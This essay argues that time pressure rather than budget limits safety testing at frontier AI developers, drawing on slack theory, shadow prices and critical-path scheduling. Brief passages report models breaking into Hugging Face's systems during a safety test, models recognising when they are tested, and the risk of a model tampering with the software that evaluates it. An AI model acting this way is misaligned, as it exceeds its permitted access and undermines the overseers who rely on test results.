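# Time pressure rather than budget scarcity as the main limit on safety work at well-funded AI developers

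## Organizational slack and the claim about AI developers

Organizational slack means the resources an organization has beyond what its current commitments need, which it can use to absorb surprises. Researchers who study industrial accidents have long described how companies lose slack when they cut costs, and how safety suffers afterward. The leading AI developers, by contrast, have a great deal of money, but people who test their models for dangers complain that they get too few days to do it. This is the basis for the claim that time pressure limits safety work at these companies more than any shortage of budget does.

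The Bhopal disaster fits the older pattern, in which an operation that is losing money cuts back on safety. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, released 41 metric tons of methyl isocyanate, a volatile and very poisonous chemical. The leak killed more than 3,800 people, according to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, a review of its health effects and legal consequences. The plant was losing money, and according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, management had cut back on staff, pay, training, and the upkeep of safeguards such as the refrigeration for the stored chemical.

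In the spring of 2024, OpenAI was preparing to launch its GPT-4o model on a date in May that its leadership had set. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* retells a Washington Post account in which three people said that members of the safety team felt pressed to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in a single week. OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests began. It presented the model on a Monday, one day before Google's annual developer conference opened, and Palazzolo and Huang, in *OpenAI's Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA 'Her'*, remarked that it may have drawn some attention away from Google. The timing is consistent with a race between the two companies but does not prove one. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that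 an OpenAI spokesman admitted the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners.

Competition also played a part in Bhopal, where it had led the subsidiary to start making its own raw materials. The resulting pressure on the plant was financial, and it lost staff and equipment, whereas at OpenAI, if the claim is right, competition put pressure on schedules.

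### What slack is and what it does for safety

The term "organizational slack" goes back to the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they treated a company as a coalition of people who want different things and stay only while they get enough in return. Suzuki (2013), in *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*, quotes their definition of slack as the difference between the resources an organization has and the payments it must make to hold that coalition together. If a firm has $100 million a year and could keep everyone for $90 million, it has $10 million of slack, whether it holds that money as cash or has already spent it on extra staff and supplies. In conventional economic theory, slack is zero in equilibrium, but Suzuki observes that even very successful organizations keep some.

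In 1981, L. J. Bourgeois shifted the emphasis from the size of the surplus to its purpose. He called slack a "cushion of actual or potential resources" with which an organization adapts to internal and external pressures. Vanacker, Zahra and Collewaert define slack more simply as whatever exceeds the minimum that routine operations require. Uncommitted slack, such as cash, has not yet been promised to any use, so managers can redirect it at once. Other kinds take longer to free, and some are less available than they appear. McDonald (2012), in *Informal Slack in Organisations*, interviewed people at six British companies, including a large distiller that had appointed a full-time innovation manager. One year into the job, and again at two years, he was still trying to shed duties from his old post because the company was short of staff.

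To see how a surplus makes an organization safer, suppose a technician at a chemical plant sees a pressure reading drift slightly out of its usual range.

1. She has to notice that the reading is odd and stop to think about it. If her round leaves no spare minutes, she writes the number down and walks on.
2. Somebody who knows the equipment has to look into it, which means that this person can put other work aside for an afternoon.
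3. The shift has to make the unit safe in the meantime. With a second pump, it can switch over and go on producing. Without one, it has to halt production, and the technician must justify an expensive stop with nothing but a strange number.
4. A crew has to repair the fault and then check that the repair worked, before some delivery date forces the unit back into service.

Each step draws on a different spare resource, and the lack of any one can stall the other steps. Money in the bank helps little that night if the plant has no second pump. *A framework for the analysis of slack in socio-technical systems* (Saurin and Werle, 2017) builds this into its method, which ranks the sources of variability in a system by how effectively the system's slack resources cover them.

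Rules and fixed duties can partly substitute for slack, and managers with thin margins like them because they expect them to keep performance steady. Schulman came to doubt that approach after studying a nuclear power plant. He argued that the plant was reliable because it managed fluctuations in working relationships and practices, which also preserved the protective functions of slack. Procedures cover only the problems their writers foresaw, so people need room to improvise when other problems arise.

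Economists in the tradition of agency theory, which studies how managers may serve themselves at the owners' expense, see slack as waste that ends up in nice offices and pet projects. The studies that Suzuki reviews disagree about whether slack makes companies more innovative. These disputes concern profit and invention more than safety, but they explain why slack is so easy to cut. A manager who must save money looks for spending she can remove without reducing output, and that spending is slack almost by definition. The saving appears in the next set of accounts, while the loss of protection stays invisible until something goes wrong, which may take years. Slack is hard to see in any case. Friedberg's *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management* describes it as partly hidden reserves, which people inside a firm use to escape management's constraints.

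Cyert and March also held that slack absorbs surplus resources in good years and serves as an emergency pool in bad ones. On that account, a company with plenty of money should be accumulating slack, so it is somewhat puzzling if its safety staff have none. *In praise of slack* (2001) defined slack as time and people that are not constantly subject to measures of short-term efficiency. A company can have money without having such time or people, which may explain the discrepancy.

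### From training to release

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes how these companies build a model. Staff first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data, and they can filter out dangerous material at this stage. They then pre-train the model, which learns general patterns from the data and becomes a base model with broad knowledge. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. These chips, together with the data centers and electricity that support them, are the developer's compute.

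In the next stage, post-training, developers give the model worked examples and reward or penalize its answers to shape how it behaves. They typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Engineers then build a usable system around the model, including features such as filters that block harmful requests and replies. The developer then deploys the system, sometimes only within the company and sometimes to customers. After release, it monitors how people use the system and updates it.

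Safety tests can begin on any checkpoint, or saved copy of the model. Some testers measure whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Others, called red-teamers, act as attackers and try to make it misbehave. OpenAI's outside red-teamers had access to snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024 until late June, well past the May 13 launch, according to company documentation quoted by the blogger miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. So the week that OpenAI's staff complained about was for one set of tests, and other testing took place before and after.

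Early copies, though, can differ a good deal from the model that customers get. Tests to decide whether a model is fit for release therefore happen mostly near the end, when post-training is almost done and the launch date is close. The testing window runs from testers' first access to a model until its release or first wide use. During this window, testers design or adapt their tests, run them, separate real findings from faults in the tests, and report. The developer then fixes what they found, with more post-training or a new filter. Afterward somebody should test again, because the fix may not have worked or may have caused another problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, for instance, that methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge can have unintended effects on its other capabilities.

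METR, an organization that tests how much AI models can do on their own, received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1, according to miclchen. OpenAI released the model on August 7, which left six days to make any changes the results might have called for, even though this was one of the longer testing windows on record. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 but could not properly check whether the final configuration worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that it did.

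A model can be released in stages. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the US government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before they go public. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that later that month OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI launched the model publicly about two weeks later, on July 9, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

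Some testers would rather start their work earlier, during training. In July 2026 OpenAI's models, acting on their own during a safety test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so a model can evidently do damage before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organization Apollo Research, who no longer considers public release the important barrier. In September OpenAI said that it would let outside groups assess models during training. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. Earlier access would give testers more time, though they would still need to examine the finished model again.

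### The four premises

The claim about AI developers rests on four premises.

1. Organizations classically lost their slack through cost-cutting. Money ran short, managers trimmed whatever did not add to output, and the spare people and equipment that might have caught a fault were gone when it came. Bhopal fits this description.
2. Frontier developers have ample money. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and these companies go on doing it. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* described OpenAI as a $300 billion company.
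3. They are short of calendar time, that is, of days that pass between two dates, as distinct from hours of work, which more people can supply. City AM, retelling a Financial Times report, wrote that OpenAI was giving evaluators days to test new models, against six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Testers who spoke to Axios in July 2026 described a similar drop, in some cases from weeks to days.
4. Rivals' releases cause the shortage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states this outright: when one company announces a breakthrough, others come under pressure to answer with releases of their own, and often cut planned safety evaluations short.

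If all four hold, remedies and theories that assume scarce money may not fit these companies. The usual remedy for an underfunded safety department is a larger budget, perhaps with a rule against diverting it to other uses. At Bhopal, that would have paid for operators, training and a working refrigeration unit. But a team that has enough staff and chips and needs three more weeks could receive another $10 million and still face the same launch date. Similarly, many theories of accidents start from pressure to save money and explain how it leads to a missing mechanic or a disconnected alarm. Where money is plentiful, the rest of the explanation holds only if time pressure weakens an organization's defenses in the same way that cost-cutting does.

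A rich company's testers can still lack resources. Those who spoke to Axios complained about short testing windows, but also about the cost of compute and caps on how often they could query a model. A developer could relieve some of these problems by spending more. The cause of the time pressure matters just as much. If a launch date is only management's preference, the company can move it and give testers more time. If the company is racing a competitor, waiting may lose it customers or its technical lead, so it will be slow to wait unless its rivals also wait, by choice or because a government makes them.

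## When time rather than money is the binding constraint

A safety team short of both time and compute can ask which shortage limits its work more. Planners answer such questions with linear programming, a branch of mathematics for finding the best plan under fixed limits. One of its main ideas, the shadow price, applies to safety testing with little change.

### Two shadow prices

Let Q(m, t) be the quality of the safety work on a new model when testers spend m dollars and t days on it. Quality could mean, for instance, the number of serious faults that the developer finds and repairs before release. The testers can spend at most M dollars and at most T days. Write Q*(M, T) for the best result they can reach within both limits. The two shadow prices are then:

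- for money, λ_M = Q*(M + 1, T) − Q*(M, T)
- for time, λ_T = Q*(M, T + 1) − Q*(M, T)

The shadow price of money is the improvement that one more dollar makes possible, and the shadow price of time is the improvement from one more day. AIMMS, which makes optimization software, defines the term the same way in its modeling guide, as the rate at which the objective changes when a limit rises by one unit.

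A limit that the best plan doesn't reach has a shadow price of zero. Suppose M is $10 million and the best plan uses only $8 million. The testers could have spent the other $2 million but had no use for it, so an extra dollar would also go unspent. Mathematicians write this as λ_M × (M − m*) = 0, where m* is the amount the best plan spends. At least one of the two factors must be zero, so money can have a positive shadow price only when the plan uses all of it.

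Both limits can bind at once. *Decision Models*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, describes a factory that makes two kinds of shelf, S and LX, which bring in $260 and $245 each before fixed costs. The most profitable plan is to make 1,900 of S and 650 of LX. The factory could assemble 1,400 LX shelves, so 750 units of that capacity are idle and adding another would add no profit. But the plan uses all the capacity for assembling S and all the capacity of the forming machines, which both kinds of shelf need, so expanding either would raise profit. One more unit of forming capacity would add $490, because an LX shelf takes half a unit and the factory could make two more. One more unit of assembly capacity for S would add $137.50, because the factory would gain a $260 shelf but have to give up half an LX shelf to form it.

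The claim about AI developers can be strong or weak. In the strong version, λ_T is positive and λ_M is zero, so testers could not improve their work with any amount of extra money. In the weak version, both are positive and time matters more. Comparing the two requires a common unit, because λ_M is measured in faults per dollar and λ_T in faults per day. Dividing λ_T by λ_M gives the number of dollars that would help the testers as much as one more day. If they would find two more faults with another day and one more with another $100,000, a day is worth $200,000 to them.

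A manager can ask whether testers would find more faults with twice the money or with twice the weeks. If only the extra weeks would help, time is the binding constraint in the strong sense. If either would help on its own, both limits bind, and she can compare the gains. If neither would help, the testers may have found nearly everything their methods can detect, or money and time may be useful only together, as when every extra week of testing needs more compute.

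Doubling is a crude measure, since a shadow price is the value of one more unit of a resource given what the team already has, so it helps to ask about small changes too. A team that gets three extra weeks may run out of compute after the first week, and money then becomes the limit.

Work records can help show whether a team was short of time or money. If tests that were ready to run sat in a queue for chips, the team needed money, but if chips sat idle while testers waited for a retrained model, it needed time. Limits on access, such as the query caps that testers described to Axios, can make time look scarce. Under a daily cap, doubling the number of weeks doubles the number of queries, but the developer could get the same result by doubling the cap.

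### What money can do to a schedule

Money can pay for more testers and chips, but whether these save time depends on the order in which the steps of the work must be done. In the late 1950s, the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed a way to calculate this. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes the method.

Planners first break a project into jobs and diagram which jobs must come before others. They then use the length of each job to calculate the earliest and latest dates it can start and finish. A job is critical if the time available for it equals its length, so that any delay in it delays the whole project. Other jobs can slip somewhat without delaying the project. The critical path is an unbroken chain of critical jobs from the project's start to its finish.

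Each job also has a normal duration, which is how long it takes when done as cheaply as possible, and a crash duration, which is the shortest possible at any price. To finish sooner, planners "crash" jobs, which means they pay to shorten them, beginning with the critical jobs that are cheapest to speed up. Shortening a job off the critical path does not bring the finishing date forward, as PMI's *Linear programming* points out. As the critical path gets shorter, other jobs become critical too, and each further day saved costs at least as much as the one before. Eventually every job on some critical path is at its crash duration, and more money cannot bring the date forward.

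Up to that point, saving time can cost surprisingly little. Kelley and Walker's first real test was the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, which a team of engineers divided into 393 jobs. The computer analysis showed that DuPont could finish two months earlier than planned at no extra cost, and four months earlier for 1% more in direct costs. Only the critical jobs, about a tenth of the total, needed speeding up. Kelley and Walker guessed that a project manager without this analysis would have called saving four months impossible, then quoted a huge price and rushed every job.

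They also described physical limits. Ten men might be available for a job when only five fit into the work space. Planners must also put two jobs in sequence if one endangers the people doing the other. More mechanics would have saved time in one project, though, where the schedule called for 27 and the company had 8, a shortage that would have lengthened the critical path by about 20%.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need time to learn the project, and teaching them takes up their colleagues' time. The number of pairs who may have to talk to each other also grows faster than the team. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for a team of four, 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. The entry *Brooks's Law* in the Jargon File,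 a glossary of programmers' slang, describes the benefit of dividing the work as proportional to the number of programmers and the effort of coordinating them as proportional to the square of that number.

Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification," according to the article *Brooks's law*. *The miserable mathematics of the man month* (Jones, 2010) quotes his more careful conclusion that the number of months a project takes depends on the steps that must follow one another, while the largest useful number of people depends on how many independent tasks there are. On this reading, the law should apply unevenly to safety work. People who test whether a model can help build a biological weapon have little need to talk to people who test whether it can break into computer networks. People who repair the model all change the same object, and one repair can undo another, so adding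 people helps them less.

The timing of the spending matters too. A specialist who joins at the start of a two-week testing window may spend much of it learning the tools, while one hired six months earlier could start testing immediately.

Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, compared a company's know-how to the water in a bathtub. A manager can open the tap further immediately, such as by raising the research budget, but the tub still takes time to fill. They also argued that spending at a given rate adds more know-how than spending the same total at twice the rate in half the time. They called this time-compression diseconomies and explained it as diminishing returns with time as the fixed input. A student in a one-year business degree may learn less than one in a two-year degree, even if the school doubles everything else.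 Testers' experience with a family of models, and the trust between outside testers and a developer's engineers, plausibly build up in the same way.

The evidence for such diseconomies is mixed. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) examined 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010 and found diseconomies in only 12%. About 88% of the projects could have been both faster and cheaper, and finishing a project one month sooner would have saved $6.3 million on average. DuPont's two free months fit that pattern. Many organizations that feel short of time evidently waste some, and a developer whose testers wait days for access to a model can eliminate that wait at almost no cost.

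But Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida measured how speed affected costs. Safety testing is more about learning something unfamiliar, so a study of companies expanding abroad may be a closer guide. In *Time compression diseconomies in foreign expansion*, Jiang, Beamish and Makino found that when companies set up subsidiaries in faster succession, fewer subsidiaries survived, and that uncertain surroundings made the effect worse. In software, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2005) studied 161 industry projects in *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort* and found that people are generally too optimistic about how far they can compress a schedule.

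### A worked example

An invented case shows how these limits combine. A developer has a new model to test. Part of the work has to go in sequence: three cycles of finding faults, retraining and retesting, at five days each, or S = 15 days. The other part is a large collection of separate tests, which would take one team P = 24 days and which any number of teams can share. With n teams, the time needed is

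t = S + P/n

One team needs 15 + 24 = 39 days, while four teams need 15 + 6 = 21 days. The table also shows the effect of adding a tenth of a day of coordination for every pair of teams, an assumption inspired by Brooks's law.

| Teams | Pairs of teams | Days needed | Days needed with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 39 | 39 |
| 2 | 1 | 27 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 21 | 21.6 |
| 6 | 15 | 19 | 20.5 |
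| 8 | 28 | 18 | 20.8 |
| 24 | 276 | 16 | 43.6 |

Adding a second team saves 12 days. Going from six teams to eight saves one day in total, but if coordination takes time, the work takes slightly longer with eight teams than with six. With 24 teams, the developer would finish later than with one.

Suppose a rival will release its model in 14 days and the developer wants to release its own by then. No number of teams can meet that date, even if coordinating them takes no time, because the three cycles alone take 15 days. Running the separate tests while engineers retrain the model would save some time, but the total still could not fall below 15 days.

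The developer can meet the date by dropping the third cycle. The sequential part then takes 10 days, and six teams can finish the separate tests in the remaining four. On paper, the developer has done nearly all the planned testing, but it has skipped the last round of repairs and the check on whether they worked. According to *Scheduling Software Development*, guidance from the US government's auditors at GAO, software teams under pressure to keep an unrealistic schedule may do much the same by cutting functional testing to a minimum or postponing rework, which consists of diagnosing a problem, fixing it and testing again.

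For the six teams in this example, the shadow price of money is zero. They have finished all the work that can be divided, and another $1 million would not produce a third cycle, but five more days would. One extra day would not be enough, so a manager who considers only a single day could wrongly conclude that time has no value either.

### Whether AI agents can turn compute into days

The example assumes that people do the testing. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, can now do some of it, and a developer with enough chips can run thousands of them at once. If the agents work well, the developer can save days of testing by buying more compute.

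AI models already do a good deal of safety testing. In 2025 Marks and colleagues built agents that look for deception and hidden goals in other models, and used them to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on automated auditing. The paper also describes Petri, a later tool in which one model invents scenarios, imitates the tools that the tested model might use, and holds long conversations with it. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests and risks, describes automated audits that covered thousands of transcripts. According to the card, staff also used the new model extensively to repair the testing software and analyze the results "under time pressure."

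The agents are more reliable at some jobs than at others. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent labor for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over the preceding six months, though, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported newer OpenAI figures from November, when agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Much of safety testing resembles watching a training run and sorting through its records, so the 79% success rate may be a better guide to what agents can do there than the 75% failure rate, though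 neither directly measures the quality of safety tests.

Agents cheaply raise n in the formula, which shrinks P/n almost to nothing, but that alone would not have met the rival's date. More importantly, they can shorten parts of each cycle. Suppose each five-day cycle has one day to find faults, two to retrain the model and two to test it again. If agents cut finding faults and retesting to half a day each, a cycle takes three days and three cycles take nine days. Five teams could then do the separate tests in 4.8 days, so the developer would finish in 13.8 days, just before its rival. Automation can therefore make a deadline achievable when no amount of hiring would, provided the remaining steps are short enough.

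Some of those steps have to wait for reasons that faster testing does not remove:

- **Retraining.** Each update to a model starts from the version that the previous update produced. More chips can speed up an update, but engineers cannot run all of the updates at the same time.
- **Human judgment.** Anthropic's usual tests could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4.6 was able to automate the work of a junior researcher, so the company relied on staff members' impressions and a survey of 16 employees. It also ran a trial of how much the model helped people with biology tasks, which took as long as the participants needed. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system.
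- **Observation in use.** Anthropic drew on pilot use of Opus 4.6 inside and outside the company. With more users, a pilot produces more conversations per day, so this step divides to some extent. A fault that appears only after weeks of continuous use will still take weeks to appear.

The last of these has become more important because models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card of a later Anthropic model, the company responded with pilot use among its own staff and with test environments that it believed the model could not tell from real work. Agents can run tests in those environments quickly, but pilot use takes calendar time.

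Agents can also save days but lower the quality of the work. Existing auditing models sometimes refuse to play a malicious user, or fail to get a harmful result, and *ANCHOR* warns that developers then underestimate the risk. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the concern that the evaluators in that system card came largely from the same family of models as Opus 4.8, so when they agreed, they may only have shared its assumptions. Anthropic acknowledged with Opus 4.6 that a model with hidden aims could tamper with the software that measures it, and that hurried staff might accept code changes they do not fully understand. The company did not think that this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6. A person can check the agents' work, but that also takes time. In the invented example, an extra day of review in every cycle would bring the sequential part from nine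 days back to twelve, and the developer would need twelve teams to finish in 14 days.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. It also names compute as a limit on progress. Both points apply to testing. As long as more chips can shorten a step on the critical path, extra money still helps, and testers who ask for compute are in effect asking for time. Once only retraining, judgment and observation remain on that path, extra agents add very little.

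### The objection that time is only money

An economist may object that time is not a separate limit, because a company can always wait. If it releases its model three weeks late, it loses three weeks of revenue and perhaps some customers, a loss it would rather avoid.

The objection is correct when delay has a smooth price, so that each extra day costs about as much as the one before. Kelley and Walker already treated time in this way. They advised managers to set the cost of a faster schedule against overheads, penalties for lateness, and the sales that a company loses when it is late to a growing market. If a day of delay costs p dollars, the company has a single budget B to divide between testing and waiting:

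m + p × t ≤ B

The developer gets the most out of that budget when λ_T/λ_M = p, that is, when the last day is worth as much to the testers as the p dollars it costs. If the developer in the example loses $5 million for each day it waits, moving the release from day 14 to day 19 to make room for the third cycle would cost $25 million. A rich company can pay that, so if it declines, it has judged the third cycle to be worth less than $25 million.

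The testers are still short of time in that case, because they cannot add days themselves. For the company's leaders, T is a choice, so complaints about a shortage of time are complaints about their priorities. The leaders may also set the value of testing too low, since the company bears the whole cost of a delay but only part of the harm if a dangerous model gets out. A delay can also cost less than it seems to, because the company can use the freed compute elsewhere. When OpenAI restricted work on one of its models in August 2026, it moved much of the freed compute to other models.

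The objection fails when missing a date causes a loss that money cannot reverse. A bid that arrives a day after a tender has closed is worth nothing, however good it is, and the bidder cannot pay to reopen the tender. More generally, Dierickx and Cool argue that a company cannot buy some of what it needs, such as a reputation or the trust of its customers, and has to build it up over years. They add that a company with more know-how often finds it easier to gain still more. If an AI developer's lead over its rivals works like this, losing it could do damage that later spending would not repair.

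It is uncertain whether a lead works like this. Dierickx and Cool also note that know-how loses value as technology moves on, and that an advantage is very hard to keep when know-how decays fast and is difficult to build in a hurry. A lead that would disappear in a few months anyway is less worth protecting. Haste can also damage trust, because a company that releases a harmful model may lose a reputation it cannot buy back either.

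When losses grow steadily with delay, a ten-day delay causes about ten times the loss of a one-day delay. With a hard deadline, nearly all the loss comes on the first day late, and the next nine days add little. A developer that has already missed such a deadline could therefore give its testers several more weeks with little further loss.

The launch of GPT-4o on the eve of Google's conference looks like a mild form of the second case. If OpenAI had launched two days later, it would have lost the chance to speak first, but it could probably have won back much of the attention. OpenAI later waited about two weeks before the public launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that a delay of that length harms a company but is not catastrophic. That wait is weaker evidence about a company that waits alone, since OpenAI could sell to approved customers in the meantime and Anthropic was under similar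 restrictions. How much a company loses by waiting alone depends largely on how close its nearest rival is.

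## What counts as slack when money is plentiful

A company that is two months ahead of its nearest rival can use one of those months for extra tests and still release first. Its lead is therefore a form of slack, although it doesn't appear in its accounts. AI developers also have other kinds of slack, some of which a manager can use within an hour and others only after months. Money can restore some kinds but not all.

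| Kind of slack | Shock it absorbs | Time needed to use it | Whether money restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | A fall in revenue or an unexpected bill | A day | Yes |
| Compute | An extra round of training or testing | Hours if chips are idle; years if someone must first build a data center | Yes, but quick delivery costs more |
| Experienced staff | A strange result that nobody planned for | Days, if they can leave other work | Slowly, because recruits must learn the models |
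| Managers' attention | A decision that cannot wait | None, if the manager is free | Barely |
| Schedule margin | A test that fails late | None | No; someone must move the date or drop planned work |
| Lead over rivals | A delay to the release itself | None | Slowly and without any guarantee |

Cash is the most flexible kind of slack, but it protects a safety test only after someone has converted it into another kind. Compute is the easiest of these to buy. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company mainly blamed compute bought under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than compute from its multi-year contracts. So a rich company can get chips sooner by paying extra, if there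 are chips available to rent.

Experienced staff are useful when something happens that no procedure covers. At the distiller McDonald studied, a mistake in a routine test produced a result nobody could explain. The analysts saw that if they could repeat the result, they would have a new way to test for a range of properties. An odd result from an AI model likewise needs someone who can see why it matters.

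Managers' attention is harder to buy. Only a few people can decide to postpone a launch, and hiring more managers gives those few only a little more time to think. In McDonald's study, the couple who ran a small software firm spent 24 hours at a country hotel once a year, out of contact with staff and customers, to work on strategy. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public (Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*), which probably left their leaders with less attention for surprises.

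Unlike cash, a company's lead shrinks when its competitors make progress, as Anthropic's would if OpenAI finished a better model. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, interprets Anthropic's plan as a race to build the most capable AI it can control. The company would then pause and use its lead for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. CA23, who criticizes the plan, expects the lead to be less than a month. METR, a single organization, had about that long just to test one model, GPT-5, before its release.

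### Time as the most valued kind

Studies of slack usually measure it in money. Some theorists call cash the most discretionary form of slack because managers have the most choice in how to use it. McDonald disputes this. At the end of each of about 30 interviews, she asked what the person would do first to encourage innovation if they were all-powerful. By far the most common answer was to provide more time. People often added that they wanted time with no set outputs or procedures, and the head of the software firm wished for "time to let things settle."

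A senior engineer at a defense manufacturer told McDonald that once a design had started, "the last thing you want is a good idea," because reworking the project would upset the timetable. The company was not short of money everywhere, since it had generously funded two teams for its most important new products. A bad test result late in an AI model's preparation would be at least as unwelcome as a good idea was to that engineer.

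Lawson's *In praise of slack: Time is of the essence* argues that companies need slack to adapt and learn, and that they should design it in deliberately. If slack means time free of constant measures of short-term efficiency, then testers who have two weeks, with every hour assigned to a planned test, have no slack. They could complete every test and still be unable to investigate a result that looked wrong.

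McDonald's evidence is limited because she studied innovation rather than safety, deliberately chose companies at the extremes, and asked people what they wished for. Staff at a plant that could not afford to run its refrigeration, as at Bhopal, might have wished for money. Her interviews still show that people can feel short of time in companies that are spending freely, and that a researcher who looks only at the accounts would miss the shortage.

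### Whether promised money is slack

In 1983, Bourgeois and Jitendra Singh divided slack into three kinds by how hard it is to mobilize. Available slack is uncommitted. Recoverable slack is already part of how the company operates, but managers could extract it in an emergency. Potential slack is what the company could draw from outside in the future, for instance by borrowing.

McDonald applies the same categories to time. Free hours are available slack. The distiller's innovation manager is recoverable slack, because the company already pays his salary and could move him to a project in trouble. Contacts at other organizations who might help are potential slack.

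The latest figures for the two largest American developers include money of all three kinds:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, same quarter | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Cash and similar funds | $146.6 billion in September 2026, including an unused credit line | over $73 billion in March 2026 |
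| Spending commitments | $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure | about $665 billion for compute at the end of 2025 |

The adjusted results leave out some costs, such as employees' stock in Anthropic's case. The revenues are not fully comparable either, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

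Anthropic's cash and short-term investments are available slack, and its credit line is closer to potential slack, because a lender still has the money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the first version of the company's stock market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about half of the $895.4 billion falls in the years through 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. In the 12 months after September 2026, $69.8 billion is due, about a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace. Some long-term contracts have take-or-pay terms, which can oblige the company to pay for capacity it does not use, so money promised on those terms is not slack.

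About $213.8 billion of the total is less firm because it belongs to arrangements that include a right to terminate or that will begin only if certain conditions are met. A contract that Anthropic can leave is recoverable slack, though how quickly it can recover the money depends on the terms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and that either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice, it would owe roughly another $3.75 billion and then save $1.25 billion each month, but it would lose the chips. Because SpaceX can also end the deal, Anthropic cannot fully rely on that compute as a reserve.

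OpenAI has less financial slack. It spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Its commitments run until 2030 and average $133 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $40 billion a year. The company expected to use up $25 billion of cash in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. On that forecast, the money it had in March would run out toward the end of 2027 unless it raised more. The figures for cash and commitments come from shareholder documents reported by The Information, which a Chinese financial journalist summarized in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026).

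A rough calculation supports the premise that frontier developers have ample money. Suppose that a three-week delay to a new model cost Anthropic all of its revenue for those weeks. This greatly exaggerates the loss, since customers would keep paying for its existing models. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would lose $3.9 billion, less than 3% of its cash and credit. The same calculation for OpenAI gives $2.3 billion, about 3% of its funds in March. Both companies could pay for the delay, and an extra safety team would cost far less. But they might permanently lose some customers, or their lead.

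The commitments can nevertheless make time scarcer, because the company has to earn enough over several years to cover them. A short delay does not increase the payments, since under a take-or-pay contract the company owes the same amount whether it releases its model this month or next. But Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending to scale AI over five years, and argues that developers can profit on such sums only by staying ahead of their competitors. Investors also expect steadily better models to justify the companies' valuations. Her article is based on interviews and does not measure the effect, but the mechanism is plausible, especially for OpenAI, which may need its investors again soon. In this way, a company's concern about money puts safety staff under time pressure even though nobody cuts their budget.

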